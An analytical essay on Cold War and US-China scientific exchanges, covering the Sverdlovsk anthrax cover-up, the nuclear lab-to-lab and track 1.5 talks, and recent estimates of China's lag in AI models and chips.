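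Because the programme broke a treaty, the Soviet state kept it even more secret than its nuclear weapons. Even senior people at Biopreparat were not cleared to know how the leadership made decisions about it. A civilian biologist could easily have worked down the corridor from a weapons project without knowing what it was for.

### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, after spores escaped from a military laboratory, Compound 19. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. According to a New York Times investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald, KGB agents seized medical records and made one survivor sign a promise to say nothing for 25 years.

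Western suspicions began with rumours, some of them badly wrong. In October 1979 an émigré newspaper in West Germany reported an explosion at a military factory and as many as a thousand deaths, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*.

Much of the argument was about how the victims had caught anthrax. People who eat infected meat can get an intestinal form, while people who breathe in spores get a form that attacks the chest. Many cases of the chest form would suggest a cloud of spores from the laboratory. But either infection can spread through the body and cause bleeding in almost every organ, so a photograph of a damaged bowel does not show how the victim was infected.

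In 1980 the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against germ weapons since the 1960s, to help assess the evidence. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he recalled why he found the meat story plausible. According to textbooks, anthrax took five to seven days to appear, yet new cases had kept occurring for six weeks. A cloud would have blown past in a day, but bad meat could sit in refrigerators. He also noticed that four villages where animals had died lay in a straight line, but thought this might be because they were on the same road.

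Meselson decided that someone had to investigate the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk itself. Through his cousin Martin Kaplan, who helped lead Pugwash, he met a member of the Soviet commission that oversaw military industry. The official had no objection to a visit, but withdrew his support after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Meselson approached Kaplan again in June 1986, as he noted in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson 1986). That August, Soviet health officials met him in Moscow, some 1,400 kilometres from Sverdlovsk, and spent three days presenting their claim that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak.

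### Moscow, October 1986

CISAC's delegation arrived six weeks later. Its leader, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, had won a Nobel prize and worked on the control of biological weapons for 16 years. According to the privileged minutes of the National Academy of Sciences (1986), the Soviet delegates were mostly serious and prominent scientists. They told the Americans privately that they had come together for the first time, and some had learned about Sverdlovsk only while preparing for the meeting. A Foreign Ministry official, Ustinov, told Lederberg that he and a colleague had briefed the delegates roughly a week earlier.

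On 9 October Vladimir Nikiforov, a physician who had treated the victims, lectured both delegations for two hours and showed slides of the autopsies. The Soviet scientists seemed as interested as the Americans. In the official account, cattle had eaten badly sterilised bone meal made from infected carcasses, and people had sold the beef illegally, without a veterinary inspection. Nikiforov counted 79 people with intestinal anthrax, of whom 15 survived, and 17 with anthrax of the skin.

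The Americans asked for more time, and the next morning they questioned Nikiforov and his assistant, Olga Yampolskaya, for another two hours. The notes by CISAC's staff member, Rusten (1986), in *Special Session with Dr. V.N. Nikiforov and Dr. Olga Yampolskaya*, show that they asked sensible questions:

- Had Nikiforov ever seen the inhaled form? He had, in Albania, and said it looked different. One of the Sverdlovsk patients did have some bleeding in the lungs.
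- Had anyone kept the strain? He had not, though a special institute might have.
- Had soldiers taken over the hospital? He insisted that there had not been a single soldier or policeman there.
- How had the rumours of a laboratory accident begun? Evgeny Sverdlov, the biochemist who co-chaired the meeting, answered with a story about a woman who had fled Kiev after the Chernobyl accident and was convinced that a friend there had lost her hair. The friend later turned up with a full head of it.

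The Americans could not check these answers, because they could not test the strain, read the case records or examine the tissue themselves. The doctors also said they had no first-hand knowledge of how the disease had spread. Ivan Bezdenezhnykh, the epidemiologist who had studied this, had died a few weeks earlier.

The accounts also disagreed. In a 1986 note, a staff member at the National Academy of Sciences pointed out that Bezdenezhnykh had told Meselson no household had more than one case, while Nikiforov remembered about ten such families. Nikiforov also described an earlier outbreak in which 27 of 37 patients died, but told the Americans the next day that all the intestinal cases he had seen before Sverdlovsk were fatal. He may not have treated the earlier patients himself, and honest witnesses often misremember details after seven years. Still, the staff member left the discrepancy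 over the earlier outbreak out of the minutes so as not to "add to the confusion".

In his first impressions, written on 12 October, Lederberg (1986) had "very little doubt" that the doctors were describing a real epidemic of intestinal anthrax. In a memo eleven days later, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979, and Soviet Compliance* (Lederberg 1986), he called the Soviet account "very likely to be true" and advised the United States to stop citing the epidemic as important evidence of a violation. He dismissed the émigrés' testimony as mostly hearsay and made the same point as Sverdlov's story, that wild rumours spread around every epidemic.

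He did not conclude that the Soviet Union was obeying the treaty. The memo said that dropping the epidemic from the list of charges did nothing to ease American concerns about secret military work, and it urged the government to keep pressing for answers about suspect sites. This good advice limited the harm his mistake could do.

### How honest scientists can pass on a cover story

Lederberg seems to have given the Soviet account extra weight because it was consistent with what he already knew. But much of what he knew came from Meselson, who had briefed the delegation in September after hearing the story from four Soviet officials, including Nikiforov and Yampolskaya. The Americans had heard the same witnesses twice, which was a much weaker check than two separate inquiries.

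The Soviet delegates added even less. Suppose Lederberg initially thought tainted meat and a leak were equally likely. Scientists who knew only what the Foreign Ministry had told them would repeat the meat story whether it was true or false, so hearing it from ten of them should have left his estimate at 50 per cent. Nikiforov's account was stronger evidence because he had seen the patients. If a doctor in his position had an even chance of telling the same story after a leak, from fear or honest error, his testimony would raise the probability of tainted meat to 67 per cent. These numbers are invented, but only a much more reliable witness would justify "very likely".

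A government that wants foreigners to believe a lie therefore has good reason to keep its own scientists ignorant. They will sound sincere because they are, and their reputations and friendships abroad will make them more convincing. At the October meeting, Sverdlov argued for scientific exchange in a way that shows the danger. He said he could discount an accusation that an American colleague was developing germ weapons if he knew the man and his work well. But knowing a scientist well is little help in judging what happens in a laboratory that the scientist has never entered.

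Nikiforov had seen sick people and corpses himself, but he relied on others for the source of the infection. Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in Sverdlovsk, had seen the pattern and timing of the cases and realised at once that food could not have caused them. He kept quiet and spent months testing meat. The Americans never met him, and if they had met him in 1986, he would probably have lied to them.

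A speaker's career can also be a reason to doubt his account. Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister who directed the response to the epidemic and briefed Meselson, was a general. Zilinskas names him as a former deputy head of the Soviet programme for defence against biological weapons. That does not prove what he knew in 1979, but he was far more likely than a Moscow physician to know what Compound 19 did. The Defence Ministry's representative at the October talks, Oleg Lisov, did not speak.

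It is hard to say whether Nikiforov believed his own lecture. He had seen the autopsies and knew what inhaled anthrax looked like, which suggests he did not. Yampolskaya, at least, seems to have wanted the truth to come out, since she later coauthored the study that disproved the official story.

Soviet diplomats could be just as ignorant. Members of the convention had agreed to report the locations of their high-containment laboratories. But according to Meselson, the Soviet Defence Ministry would not tell its own Foreign Ministry exactly where Compound 19 was. Nikita Smidovich, a diplomat who joined the academies' talks in 1988, took Meselson outside in Geneva and asked him for the coordinates. Meselson had got them from the CIA, and he passed them on.

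### Washington in 1988 and Leningrad in 1989

By May 1988, when the Soviet delegation came to Washington, the Americans were treating Sverdlovsk as a failure of communication. They said Moscow had "poorly handled" the event by refusing to give details, according to the minutes of the National Academy of Sciences (1988). They were pleased to be getting more information but pointed out that the Soviet side had still not formally published any. Sverdlovsk was not on the agenda in October 1989.

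The Soviet side was much better prepared by 1989. In 1986 most of its members had been civilian scientists new to the subject, and they were keenest to discuss joint medical research. The minutes of the National Academy of Sciences (1989) show that this time the Soviet members arrived with an outline and wanted the two groups to send their governments a joint document. Sergei Prozorovskiy, who ran a civilian institute of epidemiology, proposed that each country have a monitoring committee under its parliament. Committee members would inspect their own country's laboratories and hold permanent visas to inspect the other country's.

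The Americans had suggested sorting germs by how dangerous they were and capping the amount of each that a country could keep for research. Colonel Rayevskiy, a Soviet military scientist, objected that the limits were too loose, since he estimated they would allow 500 tons of anthrax. He was right that this was far more than any defensive research could need. He may have been sincere, but the Soviet government was already hiding its work, and a limit on paper would not have restrained it.

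On 7 October Rayevskiy took the Americans to the Institute of Military Medicine in Leningrad. The institute had never admitted foreigners, and the chief of the General Staff had given permission at the last minute. The director said the institute did no classified work and made nothing in large quantities. The visitors saw modest laboratories with a 1.5-litre cell culture system. When they asked about experiments in which people had inhaled vaccines, Rayevskiy refused to give details until the US Army agreed to collaborate.

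The tour gave the Americans a useful figure for what real defensive research might require, but they could not learn from it what was happening at Sverdlovsk or in Biopreparat's factories. Lederberg had wanted the Soviet civilian scientists to come too, because he thought it was just as important for them to see inside a military institute. None of them came, including Dmitry Lvov, who had never been there.

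CISAC's rule against joint statements led the Americans to refuse the joint document, which kept the National Academy from endorsing recommendations alongside a delegation whose government was secretly breaking the treaty. But the rule against publicity kept the minutes private, so outside epidemiologists could not see the contradictions in the doctors' story. Meselson, by contrast, published his notes on what Soviet officials had told him. Critics attacked him as an apologist, but publication allowed others to challenge the evidence.

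### The secret American programme that did not exist

Soviet officials also held a false belief, that the United States still had the germ weapons programme President Nixon ended in 1969. Soviet weapons scientists later told Zilinskas and a colleague that the KGB had regularly briefed them that the programme was continuing. They said the KGB usually claimed that the Pentagon had closed its own laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies.

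American intelligence had helped to create this belief. In the late 1960s, before Nixon's decision, the US government ran a deception that falsely implied it had a clandestine biological weapons programme. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how the government used Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the main history of the Soviet programme, quotes the historians who wrote that history as calling the deception "a horrendous mistake". They thought it might have reinforced a belief the Soviet side already held.

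It is unclear how many senior officials really believed that the American programme had continued. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the intelligence services must have seen evidence that it had ended. But these chiefs had often exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons, and officials below them had no way to check. Ovchinnikov's case for a new programme also relied on what the Americans might do with genetic engineering, so the belief was useful to people who wanted a new programme anyway.

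The talks touched on this fear, though the Americans may not have recognised it. In 1986 a Soviet political scientist, Schvedkov, said that American press reports about Pentagon germ research gave his country reason to worry. Lederberg confirmed that spending had risen to $40 million, but argued that such open debate ought to be reassuring. In 1988 Smidovich complained that the American declaration to the United Nations left out contract work, for example at universities. In 1989 Vadim Ivanov, who led the Soviet delegation, asked about private firms and American-owned laboratories abroad, and later that day he raised the subject again and said it concerned his government.

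According to the KGB's theory, the hidden programme was in universities and private firms. Lederberg replied that hundreds of private firms made biological products, and offered to answer a more specific question. His delegation also left behind an official report on American biological defence that weighed more than two kilograms. None of this could refute the theory, because someone who suspects a secret programme will not expect to find it in a published report. The Soviet delegates had also toured part of the US Army's main infectious disease laboratory in 1988, but the visit was brief and they asked why there was so much security.

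There is no sign that the talks weakened the belief. Soviet weapons work continued until Russian President Boris Yeltsin ordered it to end in 1992. Zilinskas writes that the theory about universities and companies was still in use under Vladimir Putin.

### How the truth came out

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme from its own staff. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989 and gave British and American intelligence a detailed account, and Alibek followed in 1992. That spring Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the 1979 epidemic, admitted that the programme had existed and said in an interview that military work had caused the epidemic. A retired counterintelligence officer told a local journalist that a technician at the laboratory had forgotten to replace a safety filter.

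Meselson finally reached Sverdlovsk in 1992 with a team that included his wife, the anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin. A Russian legislator had obtained a list of the victims' names and addresses from the KGB. Guillemin went door to door, asking each family where their relative had lived and worked. When Meselson plotted the answers on a satellite map, almost all of them fell in a narrow strip that began at Compound 19 and ran out of the city. The villages where animals had died lay further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Two victims' homes and workplaces lay outside the strip, but both were lorry drivers who could have passed through it.

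A strip alone might not have ruled out contaminated meat, which could also have travelled along one road. But the team obtained old weather records, which showed that the wind had blown steadily in that direction on only one day, 2 April 1979, and there was no reason for meat sales to line up with the wind. The result also showed that textbooks had misled Meselson in 1980 about how quickly the disease appears. If everyone breathed in the spores on 2 April, those who fell ill in mid-May had carried them for six weeks.

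The study, published in *Science* in November 1994, also showed that American intelligence agencies had been right about a leak but wrong about its size. They thought it involved about 10 kilograms of spores. Meselson's estimate was between a few milligrams and one gram, according to Wade's *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity* (1994), so the agencies' figure was at least 10,000 times too high. Wade pointed out that such a small amount could have come from a research experiment, which the treaty permits. The plume cannot show what the laboratory was doing, but Zilinskas says that Compound 19 mainly mass-produced germs for weapons and that the accident happened in a production building.

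### Whether the talks did more harm than good

Through the talks, a false story gained the support of a Nobel laureate and several other distinguished scientists. The harm to American policy was probably small. US intelligence agencies had concluded in the early 1980s that the anthrax came from a weapons facility, and nothing suggests that Lederberg's memo changed their minds. The Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet effort was far too large for any peaceful or protective purpose. The story did more damage in public debate, where Meselson was still calling it plausible in 1988. If the government had followed the scientists' advice to drop the Sverdlovsk accusation, it would have given up a true charge.

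Some people who met through the talks later helped correct the mistake. In 1988 Meselson had shown one of the Soviet delegates, the biologist Alexei Yablokov, around Baltimore. Yablokov later advised Yeltsin, who asked him to investigate the epidemic. When Meselson offered to help, Yablokov told him he could come if someone in Sverdlovsk invited him. Yampolskaya and two Americans from the 1988 meeting, Alexander Langmuir and Alexis Shelokov, helped write the 1994 study.

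The invitation came through a contact made under a general exchange between the two academies. An American physicist had worked in Sverdlovsk under that exchange in 1979. When Meselson telephoned him to ask how to reach his former host there, the host was sitting in the physicist's office. So the biological weapons talks were useful to the inquiry but may not have been essential.

Lederberg had known in 1986 what kind of evidence would be needed. In his notes of 12 October, he suggested visiting Sverdlovsk to interview local doctors, survivors and the families of the dead. Guillemin and Meselson did much of this six years later. Lederberg could have waited for that evidence before calling the Soviet account very likely true, but it might have taken a long time. Meselson had been asking to go since the early 1980s and got there only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

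## American and Chinese nuclear scientists since the 1990s

In May 1988, CISAC's chairman, Wolfgang Panofsky, was in Beijing trying to start talks on nuclear weapons, similar to the committee's talks on germ weapons with Soviet biologists in Washington that month. Chinese leaders already knew him because he was advising them on a particle collider. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019) reconstructs the visit largely from Panofsky's diary. Panofsky wrote there that the guest list was "somewhat frightening" because several people on it worked directly on atomic weapons.

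About 30 people came, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of the weapons programme, stayed away. T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate, arranged for Panofsky to have lunch with Zhu the next day. Lee and Zhu had gone to the United States together in 1946, when the Chinese government sent them to learn how to make an atomic bomb. Zhu promised to do his best, and a smaller formal meeting followed in October. In 1991 Zhu set up the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control as CISAC's counterpart.

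Zhu had written a report calling the partial test ban of 1963 a "big scam", because it prohibited the atmospheric tests that China still needed. In 1986 China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, ended those tests under international pressure, overruling the people who ran the weapons programme. Zhu and his colleagues realised that diplomacy could suddenly change their work, and they wanted to anticipate such changes.

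The Chinese scientists did not speak freely. Hu Side, a warhead physicist who later led the seminars, recalled that in October 1988 his team reported every night to Zhu, who suggested what to ask and what opinions to express. Their statements were therefore a poor guide to private disagreements in Beijing but a fairly good guide to official thinking. The Americans could also judge their technical points for themselves. Hu said, for example, that a 10-kiloton limit on tests would have little military meaning, because the fission bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb usually has a smaller yield than that.

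Wang thinks the talks may have helped persuade China to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. One obstacle to the test ban was China's wish to keep the right to set off nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. Medeiros (2001) writes that in 1994 the American and Chinese positions on this issue and on verification seemed irreconcilable. CISAC had argued against such explosions, and China eventually gave up the demand. But He Zuoxiu, the physicist who had resisted CISAC's case, said he changed his mind because of the pollution the explosions would cause, not because of anything Panofsky told him.

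### Visits to the weapons sites

American weapons scientists were already visiting China by another route. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives the fullest account. Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997. Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, toured China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982, collected rock cores and gave them to Los Alamos to analyse. Five more Americans visited in 1990, and their hosts knew that three of them had links to intelligence.

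The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that what visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the size of Chinese explosions more precisely. Seismologists had faced the same problem at Semipalatinsk, where the local rock made Soviet tests look larger than they were. The visits improved American knowledge of Chinese capabilities only because China let the visitors in and let them take rocks home.

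Conversation was less reliable. In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues spent a week with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads. He found the Chinese scientists candid, even about the Tiananmen Square protests. They said they needed a few more tests before the test ban to make their weapons safer. That same week, without Hecker's knowledge, the academy exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur. According to Hui Zhang's history of the programme, the test was meant to prove the principles of advanced warheads, which later enabled China to put several on one missile. China did not claim to have demonstrated a safer explosive until July 1996. The Chinese scientists had told the truth about wanting more tests but mentioned only the more reassuring reason.

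American and Chinese weapons laboratories began an exchange programme, with workshops from 1996 and joint projects from 1997. Both governments authorised and oversaw it, but it was formally unofficial, and only scientists took part. American officials limited it to arms control and the protection of nuclear materials, and representatives of six agencies supervised it. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes the main project, a demonstration near Beijing in mid-1998 of how to guard and track nuclear material. China provided the building, the material and the measuring equipment. The Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and software, but did not provide funding.

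China turned down a joint study of the seismic signals from mine blasts. The institute that had run its nuclear tests worried that the data might reveal the size of past explosions, a reasonable concern given what the Americans had done with the rock.

Hecker believes the Chinese visitors mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories trained people and organised research. Their academy later rebuilt itself on similar lines and opened its own graduate school. Hecker uses this to answer the charge of theft, but an American who feared Chinese weapons might find this knowledge more troubling than a stolen drawing because, as Hecker says, it lasts much longer.

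### The Cox report

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, a warhead for American submarine missiles. In 1998 a U.S. House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, which had been investigating satellite launches, took up the case. In the committee's 1999 report, the chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design* charged that China had stolen classified information on seven thermonuclear warheads, including all the most advanced American ones, and had used it to build and test modern weapons. The chapter also said that China collected intelligence through espionage, published material and "extensive interactions" with scientists from the American weapons laboratories.

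In March 1999 *The New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, whom officials named as Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors accused him of moving restricted files to an insecure computer, but never charged him with spying. They persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker has little sympathy for the espionage case but calls Lee's security violations egregious.

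Defenders of the exchanges replied in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* that the exchanges had been subject to elaborate controls from the start. Scholars at Stanford University said that the Cox report got some important facts wrong and drew unwarranted conclusions. In April 1999, a more balanced assessment by a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained secrets by espionage, including at least basic design information on the W88, and that these had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the secrets to inform its own designs than to copy American ones, and it had not yet seen any resulting change in China's deployed weapons. The Cox report was right about the theft but probably exaggerated how much it had helped China.

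No public evidence shows that the secrets leaked through the exchange programme. The informant appeared a year before its first workshop, so the programme cannot have been the source of the information he brought. The secrets could still have leaked during the less formal visits of the 1980s. Hecker says that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos, but he is not a neutral source, because he used to direct the laboratory.

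The Jeremiah panel had suggested a separate review of the laboratories' foreign contacts, noting that the contacts might be valuable for safety. Instead the exchanges stopped. According to Hecker, American officials strongly discouraged contact and the Chinese government broke it off.

When Hecker tried to revive the exchanges in 2004, the Chinese general in charge, Qian Shaojun, wanted a letter from the US Department of Energy saying that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The head of the American nuclear weapons agency could get officials to agree to call it "legal" but not "beneficial". Hu Side told Hecker that the general would not give way because many Chinese people had believed the Cox report, and the pioneers of the weapons programme found that even their own families suspected them of copying. No administration ever wrote the letter. In 2014 Hui Zhang was still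 proposing to restart the exchanges with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions*.

CISAC's talks continued, as did cooperation between American laboratories and China's civilian nuclear institutes. But the United States had lost one of its few sources of information about the Chinese weapons programme.

### A glossary for two nuclear powers

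In 2008 CISAC and the Chinese scientists' group published the National Research Council's *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, which covers about 1,000 terms. It drew on 20 years of their discussions and was meant for exchanges in which a misunderstood word could do harm. According to the National Academies, it led to an official glossary that the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France presented in 2015. American and Chinese experts have since tried to produce a similar glossary for AI.

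Some words caused trouble even when the translation looked correct. One example is "parity", which Roberts (2020) discusses in *Taking Stock*, a collection of papers by participants in another series of nuclear talks. Americans usually use it to mean equal numbers of weapons, but the Chinese military's official dictionary defines it as mutual vulnerability, however many weapons each side has. If an American asked China to promise not to seek parity, a Chinese officer could hear a demand to give up the ability to retaliate. Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar, avoided the problem in his own paper by suggesting that China could promise not to seek *quantitative* parity.

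The term "strategic stability" also caused confusion. The Americans used it in the Cold War sense, to mean that neither side has reason to strike first or build more weapons, while the Chinese used it more broadly for the balance of military power. When China later did not take up an American invitation to official talks on strategic stability, some Chinese experts blamed Washington for not defining the term. This may have been an excuse, but a clear definition would have removed it.

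### What the track 1.5 talks revealed

The talks that Roberts describes consisted of 22 meetings between 2004 and 2019, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid about $5 million for them, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. Serving officials and military officers attended in a private capacity, and from 2009 they included members of China's nuclear missile force. The two defence ministries held only one official session on nuclear issues in that period, in 2008, so these meetings were for most purposes the main channel for discussing them.

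The Americans had many questions about China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They learned in 2008 that Chinese leaders had reviewed whether to keep the promise, drop it or attach conditions. The leaders had decided to put improving their weapons ahead of adding more, since a big increase would clash with China's "peaceful rise". Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, writes in Roberts's collection that the Americans eventually stopped questioning whether the policy was genuine, though they still doubted that it would hold in an extreme crisis. The small size of China's forces was some evidence that the policy was genuine, because a first strike on the United States would have invited devastating retaliation and left China with little to deter further attacks.

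The talks also uncovered an American mistake about missile defence. American officials had tried to reassure China that American defences could not stop a large attack. Chinese experts answered that China did not plan a large attack, but expected to absorb a first strike and retaliate with its surviving missiles, which even a limited defence might stop. American scientists had made essentially the same argument to Soviet colleagues in the 1960s.

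Explaining a fear did not always help. The Americans said they were worried that China kept nuclear and conventional missiles in the same places, because an attack on one kind might hit the other. The Chinese side replied that this worry made it more confident in the arrangement. If the danger of hitting a nuclear missile deterred the United States from attacking, China had a reason to keep the missiles together.

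### Why the Americans stopped paying

American organisers had always hoped the meetings would lead to official talks, which one of them, Pacific Forum (2024), describes as an essential goal. By 2015 they were impatient, and subtitled their report on that year's Beijing meeting "Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue" (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations*). The Chinese experts seemed to agree unanimously that their government should accept the American invitation, but the Communist Party rejected their advice.

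The Pentagon agency ended its support in 2019. Fewer senior Chinese officers were coming, each meeting produced less that was new, and the agency wanted to spend the money on talks with allies. American officials also felt they had to carry out their threat to stop, or China would treat the unofficial meetings as a permanent substitute for official ones. Yao blames the wider collapse in relations. The Chinese side had postponed the 2018 Beijing meeting after new American sanctions on part of its military, and some participants had trouble getting visas or faced harassment at American airports.

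The decision failed to force China into official talks. Hecker wrote in July 2026 that official relations had still not produced a dialogue on limiting China's arsenal. The decision also came at a bad time, because the Americans were about to have many more questions.

### The build-up

In June 2021 *The Washington Post* reported that China was building more than 100 new missile silos in its western desert. This was the first public evidence of such construction, according to Santoro (2022) in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*. China's arsenal had for years been a few hundred warheads. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) puts it at about 600 and expects 1,000 by 2030.

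This differed from what the Americans had heard in 2008, but the Chinese participants had not necessarily lied. Leaders can change their minds, as Jervis warned, and the experts may not have known when theirs did. The party had ignored their advice about official talks, so it might well not have told them about silos. Six months before the news broke, Li Bin had written that China had no plan for nuclear parity with the United States. That may still be true, since the United States has about 5,200 warheads, but it gave readers little idea of what was coming.

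The talks had nevertheless given the Americans a good account of the pressures on China. Chinese experts had complained for 15 years that missile defences and accurate conventional weapons threatened the country's small nuclear force. Roberts, who had helped run American nuclear policy at the Pentagon, thought in 2020 that China was adding weapons partly to stay ahead of those threats. He also asked whether its leaders still preferred quality to quantity. An attentive participant would have been less surprised by the silos than someone who knew only China's official statements, but could not have predicted how many there would be.

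### Contacts since then, and what governments believed

Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005 and kept meeting Chinese weapons scientists there and in Beijing. Their workshops continued until 2022, mostly in China because the Chinese government had severely restricted its scientists' foreign travel after 2013. These meetings provided perhaps the clearest case of a changed belief leading to action. In 2004 Hecker's Chinese colleagues told him that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China. After several visits and discussions of the September 11 attacks, they took the threat more seriously, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. This account comes from Hecker, who is describing his own success, and the Olympics gave China a strong reason to act anyway. Nuclear terrorism was also an easier subject than missile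 defence, because both governments wanted the same result.

By 2026 there was much less contact. Hecker describes nuclear cooperation between the two militaries and between their technical experts as essentially non-existent, and track two talks as limited. A recent congressional report on research ties with China reminds him of the Cox report. China's weapons laboratories have kept up the links they formed with their Russian counterparts in the early 1990s.

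In *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, Wheeler (2014) advised Americans to continue such talks but not to expect too much from them. Roberts judged the track 1.5 series a success, though he took part in most of the meetings and briefly helped to organise them. The participants do seem to have understood each other better, particularly on no-first-use and missile defence. Decisions on nuclear forces that changed as a result are much harder to find. Roberts writes that by 2009 the participants had a long list of each country's misperceptions of the other, but then found that leaders seemed uninterested in dealing with them. He says American policy also did not adapt to what the meetings had revealed.

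It is fairer to judge the talks by whether the governments corrected mistakes that could lead to war than by the absence of a treaty, because China had far fewer weapons and saw little reason to accept limits. The participants found a serious mistake when they discussed Taiwan. Each side thought the other would have to decide whether to escalate to nuclear weapons. Each also thought it cared more about the outcome, and that its threats would therefore be more believable. They cannot both be right, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that either government has changed its mind.

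## What the United States and China believe about each other's AI

AI is harder to measure than the missile silos that surprised American experts in 2021, which were easy to count once satellites had photographed them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that assessments of AI are imprecise and often wrong, so governments are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Still, outsiders can test many Chinese models and photograph the buildings that hold the chips. They have much less evidence of what either government wants to do with its AI.

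### How far behind China is

President Trump says the United States is "leading China, and all others". Published measurements support him, though they differ on the size of the lead.

Most of them compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) put the leading one, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December. Ergo, an open-weight model from the American company Amazon, was 177 days behind.

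The gap looks wider in cybersecurity than in general ability. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October the *Open-weight models* page of the research group Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind on Epoch's cybersecurity index. In May Epoch had found an average lag of four months in general ability.

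The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably measure the gap more accurately.

A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In November, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, scored 65 on a widely used index of AI ability and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that capabilities now advance about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October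 2025. If so, a Chinese lab three months behind today trails by as much progress as one that was six months behind then. Two officials could therefore disagree about whether the gap has stayed the same or doubled, and both be right, because one is measuring it in months and the other in progress.

American officials also worry about a future Chinese model that matches Anthropic's Mythos at cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*. The measured gaps suggest this could happen within months, and Chinese firms already advertise products they call Mythos-like. A model can also do harm without matching the best. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

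American analysts can judge Chinese AI much better than their predecessors could judge Soviet missiles during the missile gap, because they can download a Chinese model and see what it does. Chinese analysts cannot download the best American models.

### What the chips suggest

China looks much further behind if you count chips. In November, Epoch AI estimated that a data centre in Inner Mongolia belonging to the Chinese technology company Huawei had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* bases the estimate on satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment.

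Huawei also makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory for its chips as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computation from each gigabyte. Multiplying these figures gives Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's output of computing power. The same calculation for 2026 gives roughly 200 times.

Two things may help explain how China can be only months behind with so few chips of its own. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, and some have rented them in data centres elsewhere in Asia, though Washington has recently tightened the rules. Training a leading model may also take less computation than most people thought. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train,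 according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that outsiders generally overestimated the figure and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

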